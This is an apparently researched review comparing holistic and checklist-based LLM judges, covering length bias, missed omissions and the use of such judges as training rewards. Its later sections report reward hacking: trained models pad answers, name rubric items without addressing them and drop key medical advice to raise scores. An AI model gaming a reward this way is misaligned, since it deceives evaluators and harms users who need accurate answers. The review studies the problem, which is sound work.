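Lin also looked at whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. The GPT judges gave GPT answers an average of 0.874 and Claude answers 0.886, while the Claude judges' averages for the two differed by only 0.003. This is reassuring for GPT and Claude, although the comparison can't separate a family preference from a real difference in quality.

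To find out what the rubric contributed, Lin removed parts of it for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, and 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Official answer and scoring criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well made the judges disagree more and raised scores by 0.074 on average. These tests measured reliability, not length bias, so they don't show whether removing the rubric would make the judges favour longer answers.

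The results are weaker evidence for choosing between holistic and decomposed judging than the title suggests. Only six of the 24 questions had more than one scoring criterion, so the judges seldom had much to split up. Most of the effect came from giving judges the official answer, which a typical instruction to an AI model doesn't come with. On the essay questions in the rubric tests, which are probably closest to an open-ended writing request, the six writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever the judges received.

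### One sentence of filler

Zhang ran a padding test on both kinds of design, although the task was to decide whether a reference text supported an answer. The test added one sentence of filler to each answer and counted how often the verdict changed:

| Verdicts changed by padding | Judge lists claims first | Holistic judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 40 common misconceptions | 1 | 0 |
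| GPT-4.1, 40 common misconceptions | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50 questions with several answers | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, 50 questions with several answers | 3 | 5 |
| Total out of 180 | 6 | 7 |

The difference between six and seven is negligible. The changes ranged from 0% to 10% of verdicts, and some may be ordinary variation between runs.

The test was also too easy. The added sentence states that it is "extra stylistic filler" and shouldn't change the factual content. Real padding is harder to spot because it looks like an explanation or useful advice. The holistic prompt, unlike the other, also lists robustness to style bias among its criteria.

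### Why a list can reward length

Most items on a list are used to check whether something is present. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified almost 13,000 items from model-written lists for 500 prompts. Items that reward a response for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, while items that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

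They then followed one model's responses to medical questions as the responses grew longer during training. Among responses to the same prompt, satisfaction of the "presence" items correlated with length at 0.525, while the correlation for the other items was almost exactly zero.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the model's early responses, which averaged 2,086 characters, with its late ones, which averaged 5,778. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made decomposed judgments using the lists, they preferred the long response on 85.8% of prompts, but without the lists they preferred the short one on 78.4%.

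The judges had good reasons to prefer the shorter responses, since they rated the long ones less accurate and less relevant. But when judging without a list, they were also told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. A holistic judge with a vaguer prompt might have chosen differently. On HealthBench, where the lists contain more penalties and the responses grew less, the two methods agreed on 58.5% of the pairs with a clear winner, compared with 27.8%.

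Two other medical studies found that scores rise with length. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models were asked for concise, normal or detailed answers, and their criterion-based scores rose by about 0.058 per 1,000 extra characters, on a scale of 0 to 1. Some of that gain is surely deserved, because the detailed answers contained more medical content. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) looked at overall rankings and rubric scores from the same judges. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking and 0.59 points on the rubric. Both methods favoured longer answers, but places and points are different units, so these figures can't show which method favoured them more.

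Lists for explicit instructions may be less vulnerable than medical ones because many instructions set limits. In the hotel example, a response fails if it has an eleventh review, a two-sentence review or a three-sentence summary. But the list doesn't cover text around the reviews, so a model could add a friendly introduction, a paragraph on how to use the reviews and an offer to write more, and still meet all eight requirements.

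The danger is greater when the request is open-ended. Suppose a user writes, "I'm leaving in five minutes to look at a second-hand bike. What should I check?" A model turns this into eight questions about the response. Six are about whether it covers the frame, the brakes, the gears, the wheels, the size and how to tell if the bike is stolen. The other two are whether it explains how to negotiate the price and whether the advice is thorough.

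One response meets all eight requirements in 900 words. Another meets the first six in 300 words but leaves out the price and doesn't seem thorough, so it scores 6/8. The user would probably prefer the short one, because reading the long one would take about four of the five minutes. A good holistic judge might notice this, but one that favors detail would make the same mistake as the list and score the long response higher.

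The eighth question causes a separate problem. Questions such as "Is the advice thorough?" or "Is it helpful?" call for an overall impression, so a judge's preference for length or polish can affect the verdict on that item. A longer response then gets credit twice, once for the extra content and once for the impression it makes.

### Adding items against padding

The obvious remedy is to add an item that penalises excess. In the bike example, it could ask whether the user can read the response in about a minute. But one such item isn't enough to change the result, because the long response is two items ahead:

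| How the responses are scored | 900 words | 300 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original eight items | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Ninth item on reading time, equal weight | **0.89** | 0.78 |
| Ninth item counts three times | 0.73 | **0.82** |
| Length deduction, HealthBench Professional rate | **0.90** | 0.76 |
| Length deduction, HealthBench Hard rate | 0.73 | **0.77** |

The last two rows use a formula from HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for questions from health workers, and assume six characters per word. The formula, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives it, is

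adjusted score = *s* − *c*(ℓ − 2000)

where *s* is the score from the criteria and ℓ is the number of characters. The rate *c* is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains some. The bike example has a different winner at each rate, so whoever sets the rate is deciding how much length should cost.

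The choice also matters on real benchmarks. After the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scored 25 on HealthBench Hard and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41. Their average response lengths of about 4,100 and 1,700 characters imply original scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the adjustment.

In the clinical reasoning benchmark, by contrast, adjusting for length left the ranking of ten models unchanged on real patient records and changed it only a little on simplified cases. The researchers caution that they estimated the effect of length from two models and applied it to all ten.

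A fixed deduction takes the same number of points from 1,000 characters of repetition as from 1,000 characters of necessary warnings. It also gives developers a target. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system made up of several AI agents, calculated which lengths scored best under HealthBench Professional's formula and told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score improved. The shorter answers may well have been better for readers, but the system aimed for a length that suited the formula, whatever the question.

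An item written for the particular request avoids some of these problems because it can allow a long answer where the user needs one, but it still has to define excess. With "The response contains no unnecessary content," the judge must decide what is necessary, and so relies on an overall impression again. Code can easily check "The response has at most 300 words," but the user never set that limit, and a 310-word answer would fail. For the bike request, the judge could check whether someone could read and remember the advice in five minutes, which is at least based on what the user wrote.

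## When does one overall judgment do better?

A holistic judge can consider anything it notices in a response, while a decomposed judge can only reward or penalise what is on its list. An overall judgment should therefore do better when the list leaves out something important, or when a response is better or worse than its separate parts suggest, and both happen. But the experiments that seem to most clearly favour overall judgments are about question answering and legal work, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were better.

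### Requirements nobody wrote down

*RubricBench* gives two examples of requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. An explanation of blockchain for the user's grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people should have rest breaks and accessible routes. A decomposed judge that checks only the stated requirements would give full marks to a tour with steep stairs and nowhere to sit. A holistic judge could mark it down even if no one had thought of stairs in advance.

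When a list of requirements is incomplete, one solution is to write a better list. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *EverydayBench* for 77 everyday tasks for AI agents, such as choosing products and planning trips. At least three people agree on the criteria for each task, including those that the user would reasonably expect but doesn't state. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on preparing for cold weather. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, has a category of criteria for points that a well-informed person would expect.

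How far this reply goes depends on who writes the list, as Zhang and colleagues' results for individual judges show:

| Agreement with human preferences | No list | Judge's own list | Human-written list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items picked at random from the human-written list, compared with 58.0% with its own complete list. The five methods for generating lists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human-written items, and more than half of the items they produced matched no human item.

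The researchers chose pairs that mislead holistic judges, which makes the second column look worse. Even on these pairs, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro gained only about three points from a list they wrote themselves, so such a list might well make judgments worse on ordinary pairs. Shen and colleagues found that kind of loss on Chatbot Arena votes when the judge used criteria written from the request alone. An overall judgment may be better if the only list available is one a model wrote in a single attempt.

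Careful human authors can't foresee everything either. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with reports on security problems in 12 invented company cloud systems. They wrote six yes/no checks for each system, then gave the judge an inventory containing one more real weakness that the checks didn't cover and a report that didn't mention it. Using the six checks, the judge caught none of these omissions. It caught all 12 using another list that included the open question of whether the report mentioned every other real weakness.

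An open question like that is a small overall judgment inside a judge that otherwise scores each requirement separately. It worked here because the judge could check the inventory for gaps. A judge that has to decide whether a walking tour leaves out "anything else important" has no inventory, so it would have to identify the missing rest breaks on its own.

A holistic judge's freedom to penalise omissions is of little use if it doesn't look for them, and the holistic judges in this study didn't reliably notice them. When asked for a free-form verdict with no list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that missed one of the two main findings, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75%. The prompt didn't tell the judges to check for completeness, so a better prompt might have helped.

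Open questions are also easy to lose. When Asgari and colleagues asked Opus to review and improve the lists, it deleted the open question from nearly all of them, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to 25% in one series of revisions and to 8% in another. Anyone who insists that every item be specific will tend to make the same mistake. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) takes specificity quite far by requiring each generated item to quote the task word for word. This should keep out invented requirements, but an implied requirement has no wording of its own to quote, so the list's author would have to attach "rest breaks" to a phrase such as "for elderly people".

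### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang's study of question answering measured how well judges notice omissions. The judge compares an answer with a reference answer and decides whether the reference supports it fully, partly or not at all. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference should count as partly supported. Zhang compared four designs, each using a single call:

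- The judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each one against the reference.
- The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- The judge does both.
- The judge considers correctness, completeness and other qualities without listing claims (the holistic design).

Each of three data sets supplied 200 questions with two answers each, making 400 verdicts. One answer was always an exact copy of the reference. In ASQA, whose questions can have several correct answers depending on how one reads them, the other answer covered only half of the possible readings. These are the results for ASQA:

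| Accuracy on ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splits the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Splits both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | not tested |
| Splits the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | not tested |

One overall judgment was 7 to 16 points more accurate than splitting the answer, but 12.5 to 21.3 points less accurate than splitting the reference, which used under 30% more tokens than the overall judgment.

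For example, one question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. An answer with only the first date makes a single claim, which the reference confirms, so splitting the answer doesn't reveal that the second date is missing. Opus therefore called the answer fully supported when it split the answer, but partly supported when it judged holistically or split the reference.

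The wording of the prompts could explain some of the gap, since the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer didn't. Zhang reworded the splitting prompt to ask for completeness and tested it on 50 of the ASQA answers. Opus still got 78% right with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer was slightly more accurate than judging it as a whole (by 0.5 to 3.3 points). So splitting seems to help with finding errors in an answer, but not with finding what is missing. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly found that judges detected errors in AI research agents' work more accurately when they examined one step or one piece of a report at a time than when they judged the whole.

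*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites Zhang's work as evidence that splitting up a judgment can make omissions harder to detect. Splitting up the answer can have that effect, but the design that detected omissions best also split something up.

Listing an instruction's requirements is probably similar to splitting the reference, because both give the judge a list of what the response should contain before the judge looks at it. Zhang didn't test instructions, so this is an inference. If it is right, these results favour decomposed judging over holistic judging, at least when the list contains everything that matters and little else.

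A smaller test shows what happens when the list contains too much. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by a looser standard, closer to whether they were factually correct. Nine ASQA answers that had counted as partly supported became fully supported, because they were correct without being exhaustive. The order of the designs then reversed for all three judges:

| Correct verdicts out of 60 | Original labels | Looser labels |
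| --- | --- | --- |
| Splits the answer | 48 to 53 | 54 to 55 |
| Holistic | 50 to 55 | 52 to 53 |
| Splits the reference | 55 to 59 | 50 to 52 |

The differences under the looser labels are tiny, and the labels came from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts. But the reversal is easy enough to explain, because the judge that split the reference penalised omissions that Zhang didn't mind. Someone who asks when work on the bridge started probably wants one date and won't mind if the answer leaves out the arch. A decomposed judge will make the same mistake with an instruction if its list includes things the user doesn't care about.

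### When the parts and the whole disagree

Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story of under 300 words with a dragon, a lighthouse and a happy ending. A response could meet all four requirements and still be a bad story if the dragon appears in only one sentence and has nothing to do with the rest. Similarly, the long medical responses that Mahmoud and colleagues studied beat the shorter ones on completeness but lost to them on overall quality.

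Adding the question "Do the events form a coherent story?" would improve the list, but only a little if all items have equal weight. An incoherent story would score 4/5, and so would a delightful one that runs to 310 words. The new item also calls for an overall judgment, as "Is the advice thorough?" does.

Huang and colleagues accept this and use both kinds of judgment. Code checks what it can, and an AI judge compares factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites. The judge then rates each part of the result from 1 to 5 on qualities such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5. A formula combines the ratings. On 72 parts of 16 tasks, GPT-5.4's ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another (kappa 0.63 against 0.64). A failed check informs the rating but doesn't normally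 fail the task by itself, because a problem such as an unreachable web page may hardly matter to the user.

A response can also fail on one of its parts when the whole is fine. Asgari and colleagues tested this with 160 AI-written answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a data set in which people have marked any content that the source text doesn't support. Half of the responses were faithful to their sources. The same AI judge assessed them in three ways:

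| What the judge received | Faithful responses it passed |
| --- | --- |
| Ten separate checks, all of which had to pass | 41.2% |
| The same ten checks in one paragraph, with one overall verdict | 75.0% |
| No checks, with one overall verdict | 80.6% |

The checks have the same content in the first two rows, so comparing those rows is an unusually direct test of separate verdicts against one overall verdict. The separate verdicts did much worse. One check prohibited conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed this check, even though answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference. When the judge read the checks as a paragraph, it could treat a borderline inference as unimportant.

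The result reflects the all-or-nothing formula as much as the separate verdicts. In the cloud-security test, only 5.6% of correct reports passed a model-written list under that rule, but 69.4% passed when the researchers allowed one "no" among the same verdicts. The strict checks did catch more of the unfaithful RAGTruth responses, 95.0% compared with 88.1% for the judge with no checks.

The difference almost disappeared when the items were good. With the six checks the researchers wrote for each cloud system, the judge passed 95.8% of correct reports with separate verdicts and 97.9% with one overall verdict. It caught every planted flaw either way. In these experiments, then, an overall verdict helped mainly by keeping bad items from failing good responses. None of the tasks was ordinary instruction following, but an overly strict item such as "every sentence is engaging" could fail good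 responses there too.

### When requirements conflict

A request for "a complete beginner's guide to baking sourdough, in 50 words" is almost impossible to satisfy. A response of 50 words will leave out important steps, and a complete one will exceed the limit. Each fails one requirement, so a decomposed judge with equal weights gives them the same score. If the user mentions that the guide has to fit on a jar label, the short one is clearly better, and a holistic judge can take that into account.

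Milder conflicts, where instructions are hard to follow together but don't contradict each other, are common. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) measures how hard each pair of instructions is to follow together, and attributes part of the drop in compliance with longer lists of instructions to such conflicts. *ConInstruct* (2025) added contradictory constraints to instructions and found that models then met the original ones significantly less often. If a judge scores both sides of a contradiction as ordinary, separate requirements, it will penalise any response, including one that points out the contradiction.

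A careful author can deal with this by writing items about the conflict itself. In one of the RubricBench examples, a user asks for Java code that converts every query written in SQL, a common language for requesting data from a database, into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human annotators considered this unrealistic, so their list required the response to say so and to state which cases its code covers. The model-written list required particular software libraries and full coverage, so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that stated its limits.

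Weights and dependency rules can also set priorities between requirements. But the rubric's author can settle only the conflicts they foresee, and ten requirements make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. As *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* points out, any two of three instructions may be easier to follow than all three. Combining requirements into one item is risky too. Mahmoud and colleagues found judges passing two-part criteria after confirming only one part.

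An overall judgment doesn't guarantee sensible priorities either. With the human-written list for the SQL task, one judge had to choose between two poor attempts. One tried to convert the queries, while the other compiled but had only comments where the conversion code should have been. The judge chose the program that compiled, reasoning that compiling was the central requirement.

### Quality that is easier to recognise than to describe

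If a user asks for a funny wedding toast, a checklist can include naming the couple, lasting under two minutes and not mentioning former partners. These items don't help a judge choose between two toasts that meet them all. "Is the toast funny?" is closer to what the user wants, but a yes/no answer can't distinguish a toast that gets a polite smile from one that makes the whole room laugh. A judge who reads the two toasts side by side might be able to tell within a minute which is funnier.

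Ties like this happen even with good lists. In another RubricBench example, two pieces of advice about drinking enough water met every item on the human-written list, so the judge had to choose between them on other grounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no items may miss gradual differences in quality in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues tested whether experienced professionals can recognise quality that their rubrics don't capture. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court filing. For each task, a lawyer saw three versions of the work and either scored each one against an expert-written rubric or chose the better version in each of the three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The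 preferences matched the intended order of quality far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The gap in rank correlation is so large partly because the correlations are based on many lawyers' combined judgments. Lawyers gave an average of 17 preferences per task for each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer independently picks the intended winner 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. Combining the rubric scores helped much less. The best level had a higher average rubric score than the lowest on only 57% of tasks, but it came out ahead on 97% when the preferences were combined.

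### How JudgmentBench defined quality

The comparison depends on whether the three versions differed in quality as intended. Their prompts differed only in a setting of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", which applied to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. An experienced lawyer considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 also compared versions side by side and preferred "excellent" to "good" 69 times out of 100. Many versions may therefore not have been better than the ones ranked below them, and this check used the same kind of judgment that later did better in the comparison.

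The rubrics seem to have done poorly because their items didn't separate the versions well, not because criteria were missing. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities, although most of them concerned completeness. But about three quarters of item-by-item comparisons between two versions were ties. An "excellent" version scored higher on an item than an "intermediate" one only slightly more often than it scored lower (14.1% of all comparisons against 10.5%).

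A more serious problem is that the version with the higher quality setting was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A judge that ignored the law and always chose the longer document would have easily beaten the lawyers.

To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker version so that it was longer than the "excellent" one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of these changed pairs. The lawyers had chosen the "excellent" version 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time after the change.

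If length helps the longer version equally in both cases and nothing else changes, the "excellent" version would win about 57% of the time at equal length. The rubric scores got a similar share of single comparisons right, 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The 57% estimate may be too low, because a longer "intermediate" version probably contains more useful analysis, which would have given the lawyers a good reason to change their minds. Either way, the original result can't show that the lawyers were recognising subtle qualities that a rubric would miss.

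All eight AI graders also did better when stating a preference than when using the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of single comparisons by preference and 46.5% with the rubric. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%. The researchers didn't repeat the length test with AI graders, so a preference for long documents could explain much of Opus's high preference score.

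The rubrics' penalties also explain part of GPT-5.4's poor result. Its scores for the three quality levels break down like this:

| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For meeting criteria | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Penalties | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The "excellent" versions earned the most points but lost even more in penalties. Ignoring the penalties raised the share of tasks on which "excellent" beat "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. GPT-5.4 may have penalised longer documents unfairly, or those documents may have contained more errors and irrelevant material. If they did, the penalties were correct and the intended order was wrong.

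### Comparing and splitting are separate choices

JudgmentBench changes two things at once. The lawyers who stated preferences made an overall judgment and also saw two versions side by side, while those who used rubrics scored one version at a time. People generally find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either, so preferences might have won even if splitting up the judgment did no harm. Separating the two effects would take all four combinations:

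| | One response at a time | Two responses side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Overall judgment** | not tested | lawyers' preferences |
| **Separate criteria** | lawyers' rubric scores | not tested |

Shen and colleagues' comparison has the same two gaps, because their holistic judge chose between two responses while their decomposed judge scored each response separately.

Two earlier studies each compared two of the four combinations. Judging each requirement separately helped in Wen and colleagues' study, where the judge scored one response at a time, but hurt on average in Liu and colleagues' study, where the judges compared two responses side by side.

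But the first judge checked each instruction's requirements while the others compared general qualities, and that could explain the difference just as well. A judge that used a good list to compare two responses requirement by requirement might do better than either kind, but none of these studies tried this on instruction following.

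## Does it matter which kind of judge supplies the reward in training?

Yes, but which kind works better varies between studies. In the most direct test on instruction following, a reward based on separate requirements produced a better model than one overall score from the same judge. In medicine, adding up verdicts on each item in a list did more damage than letting a judge read the same list and give one score. Models learned to exploit both kinds of reward.

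### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write responses like those with higher rewards. In a common version, the model answers the same instruction several times, and the training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight sets of hotel reviews, and the judge gives seven of them 6/8 and one 7/8. Training makes the 7/8 set more likely and the others less likely. If the judge gave the extra point by mistake, the model learns from it just as it would from a real improvement.

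If a judge wrongly accepts something that occurs in one response out of a hundred, the benchmark score barely changes, so a one-off evaluation can hide the mistake. In training, however, those responses keep earning above-average rewards, so the model writes more and more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Before training, in 10.3% of its verdicts, the judge passed an item that a panel of three stronger judges failed. During training, the researchers looked only at items for which the model had gained credit since the last check. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end.

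*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* objects that one overall score doesn't show which parts of a response are strong or weak. This matters to a person reading the verdicts, but the usual training methods also reduce separate verdicts to a single number, so the model never learns directly which requirement it failed. If separate verdicts make a better reward, it must be because their total is more accurate than an overall score or picks up differences that an overall score misses.

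### A checklist or one score from the same judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of judge on ordinary chat instructions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family acted as the judge and also wrote the checklists, by looking at responses of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail.

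The judge rated each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such ratings. If a program could test an item, they averaged in the program's result too. The small model wrote two responses to each instruction, and training pushed it towards the one with the higher weighted score. In the single-score condition, the same judge rated the whole response from 0 to 100, also 25 times, with almost the same prompt but no checklist.

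Two other baselines used reward models. In a third, the judge rated four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty.

| Reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| One score from the judge | 76.1 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four general qualities | 80.0 | 80.8 | 77.7 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
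| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 83.5 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Reward model (Skywork) | 82.0 | 79.4 | 78.5 | **50.3** | **41.5** |
| Checklist | **84.1** | **84.4** | **80.3** | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks measure the share of requirements met. A model trained on checklists should do well on InFoBench because the test is so similar to the training. The last two benchmarks are more informative because a judge compares whole responses, and the figures here include corrections for style or length. The checklist model still beat the single-score model by about four points on both, so its advantage didn't come only from the similarity between training and test.

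But Skywork also gives one overall score, and it beat the checklist on both of those benchmarks. It did worse than the checklist on the other three, and the model trained with it met fewer requirements on FollowBench and IFEval than before training. At least for Skywork, the paper's title therefore holds for checking requirements but not for general preference.

The single-score judge may have failed because it missed obvious differences between responses. When the request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, the judge's average scores were 95.2 and 0, respectively. Viswanathan and colleagues chose this example to make their point, but if a judge often gives good and bad responses the same score, the model being trained can learn little from its scores.

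The checklist reward also had extra help from the programs and from a "universal requirement" in every list to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. The researchers added this requirement after early models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The checklist still helped without the programs, though by less. On FollowBench, the share of instructions with every requirement met was 71.4% before training, 73.8% after training with the judge's checklist ratings alone, 73.6% with the programs alone, and 75.3% with both.

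How the model wrote the lists mattered at least as much. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, training worked just as well on InFoBench (84.3), but scores on FollowBench (82.5) and IFEval (77.9) were no better than before training. The researchers didn't report how these lists affected the whole-response benchmarks.

### One score from a judge that has read the list

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one condition, the judge gave a verdict on each checklist item, and a formula added up the verdicts with fixed weights. In another, a middle option between separate and overall scoring, the judge read the same checklist and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. The second method gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe the fixed sum as sometimes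 "brittle".

A separate experiment on HealthBench shows how much the list helped a judge that gave one score:

| What the judge had | Trained model's score |
| --- | --- |
| The question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list written by people | 34.8% |
| A list written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest list-based method significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points on 1,000 questions. Having either a list or a reference answer helped far more than the choice between them. HealthBench also scores responses against lists of criteria, which favours models trained that way. Their multiple-choice science test doesn't have this problem, and there training with the list-based overall score beat training with the plain one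 by up to 7% in relative terms.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made a tighter comparison, using identically worded criteria under different scoring rules. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions and evaluated it in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care.

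| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Item verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Credit only for complete groups of items | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum of the verdicts for each requirement cut the appropriateness of the model's answers by more than half. Training on one overall score avoided nearly 40% of that loss. It also gave better coverage, even though coverage is the kind of test the other model had been trained for. Shorter answers hardly helped. With every method, the answers were still far less appropriate than before training.

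The researchers found a likely cause by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore drop the advice, mention an extra medical term, and earn a higher reward. After training, the model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

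Medicine was the worst of the four areas tested. Appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but rose by 16 points in writing. In blind comparisons without a list, two AI judges almost always preferred the writing of the model trained on summed verdicts to that of the untrained model. They also preferred its dialogue, by smaller margins. Ordinary instructions are probably more like the writing and dialogue tasks, so the medical results shouldn't be taken as typical. In dialogue, though, one overall score worked better than summed verdicts in all three repetitions.

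### Credit for each requirement, or only for all of them

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to follow instructions, using item verdicts as the reward. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations with requirements written by people. It covers complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. They trained one model to write lists of requirements for the training prompts and another to check responses against those lists. Measured against human verdicts, the checker's F1 score was 0.728, up from 0.515 before it was trained and about the same as o3-mini's.

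They compared a reward for the share of requirements met with an all-or-nothing reward:

| Responses meeting every requirement | Complex requests | Earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| Reward for the share met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |

The all-or-nothing reward raised the average by 6.7 points, compared with 2.2 for partial credit. But the benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring, so this reward trained the model for what the test measured. The middle row is also odd, with a large loss on complex requests and a large gain on earlier turns. The row would look much more ordinary if those two figures had been swapped by mistake, which wouldn't affect the average.

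The all-or-nothing model also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge and 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored about 90%. Both benchmarks also check specific requirements. He et al. didn't train a model on an overall score, so they showed that training on item verdicts can improve instruction following, but not that it works better than training with a holistic judge.

Pan and colleagues suggest that partial credit can make learning more effective, but these results are evidence against that. So are the medical results, where the best rewards didn't give separate credit for each item. The trouble may come less from checking requirements separately than from giving separate credit for each. A model can then earn credit for the easy requirements without meeting the hard ones.

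However, if every response to an instruction fails under a strict reward, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that instruction. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged the whole medical list into one unit, about two thirds of the groups of responses received identical rewards. Training with Lv and colleagues' strict dependency rule also produced slightly worse models than training with a plain weighted sum. How strict the reward should be probably depends on how often the model can already satisfy the whole list.

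### How models exploit item verdicts

A model can exploit the judge or the list of requirements. It exploits the judge by writing something that gets a "yes" without meeting the requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 such cases into three types of about equal size. The judge either accepted a response that met only part of a requirement with several parts, credited the response with something it hadn't said, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. Training mainly increased the number of these cases and didn't change the mix of types much.

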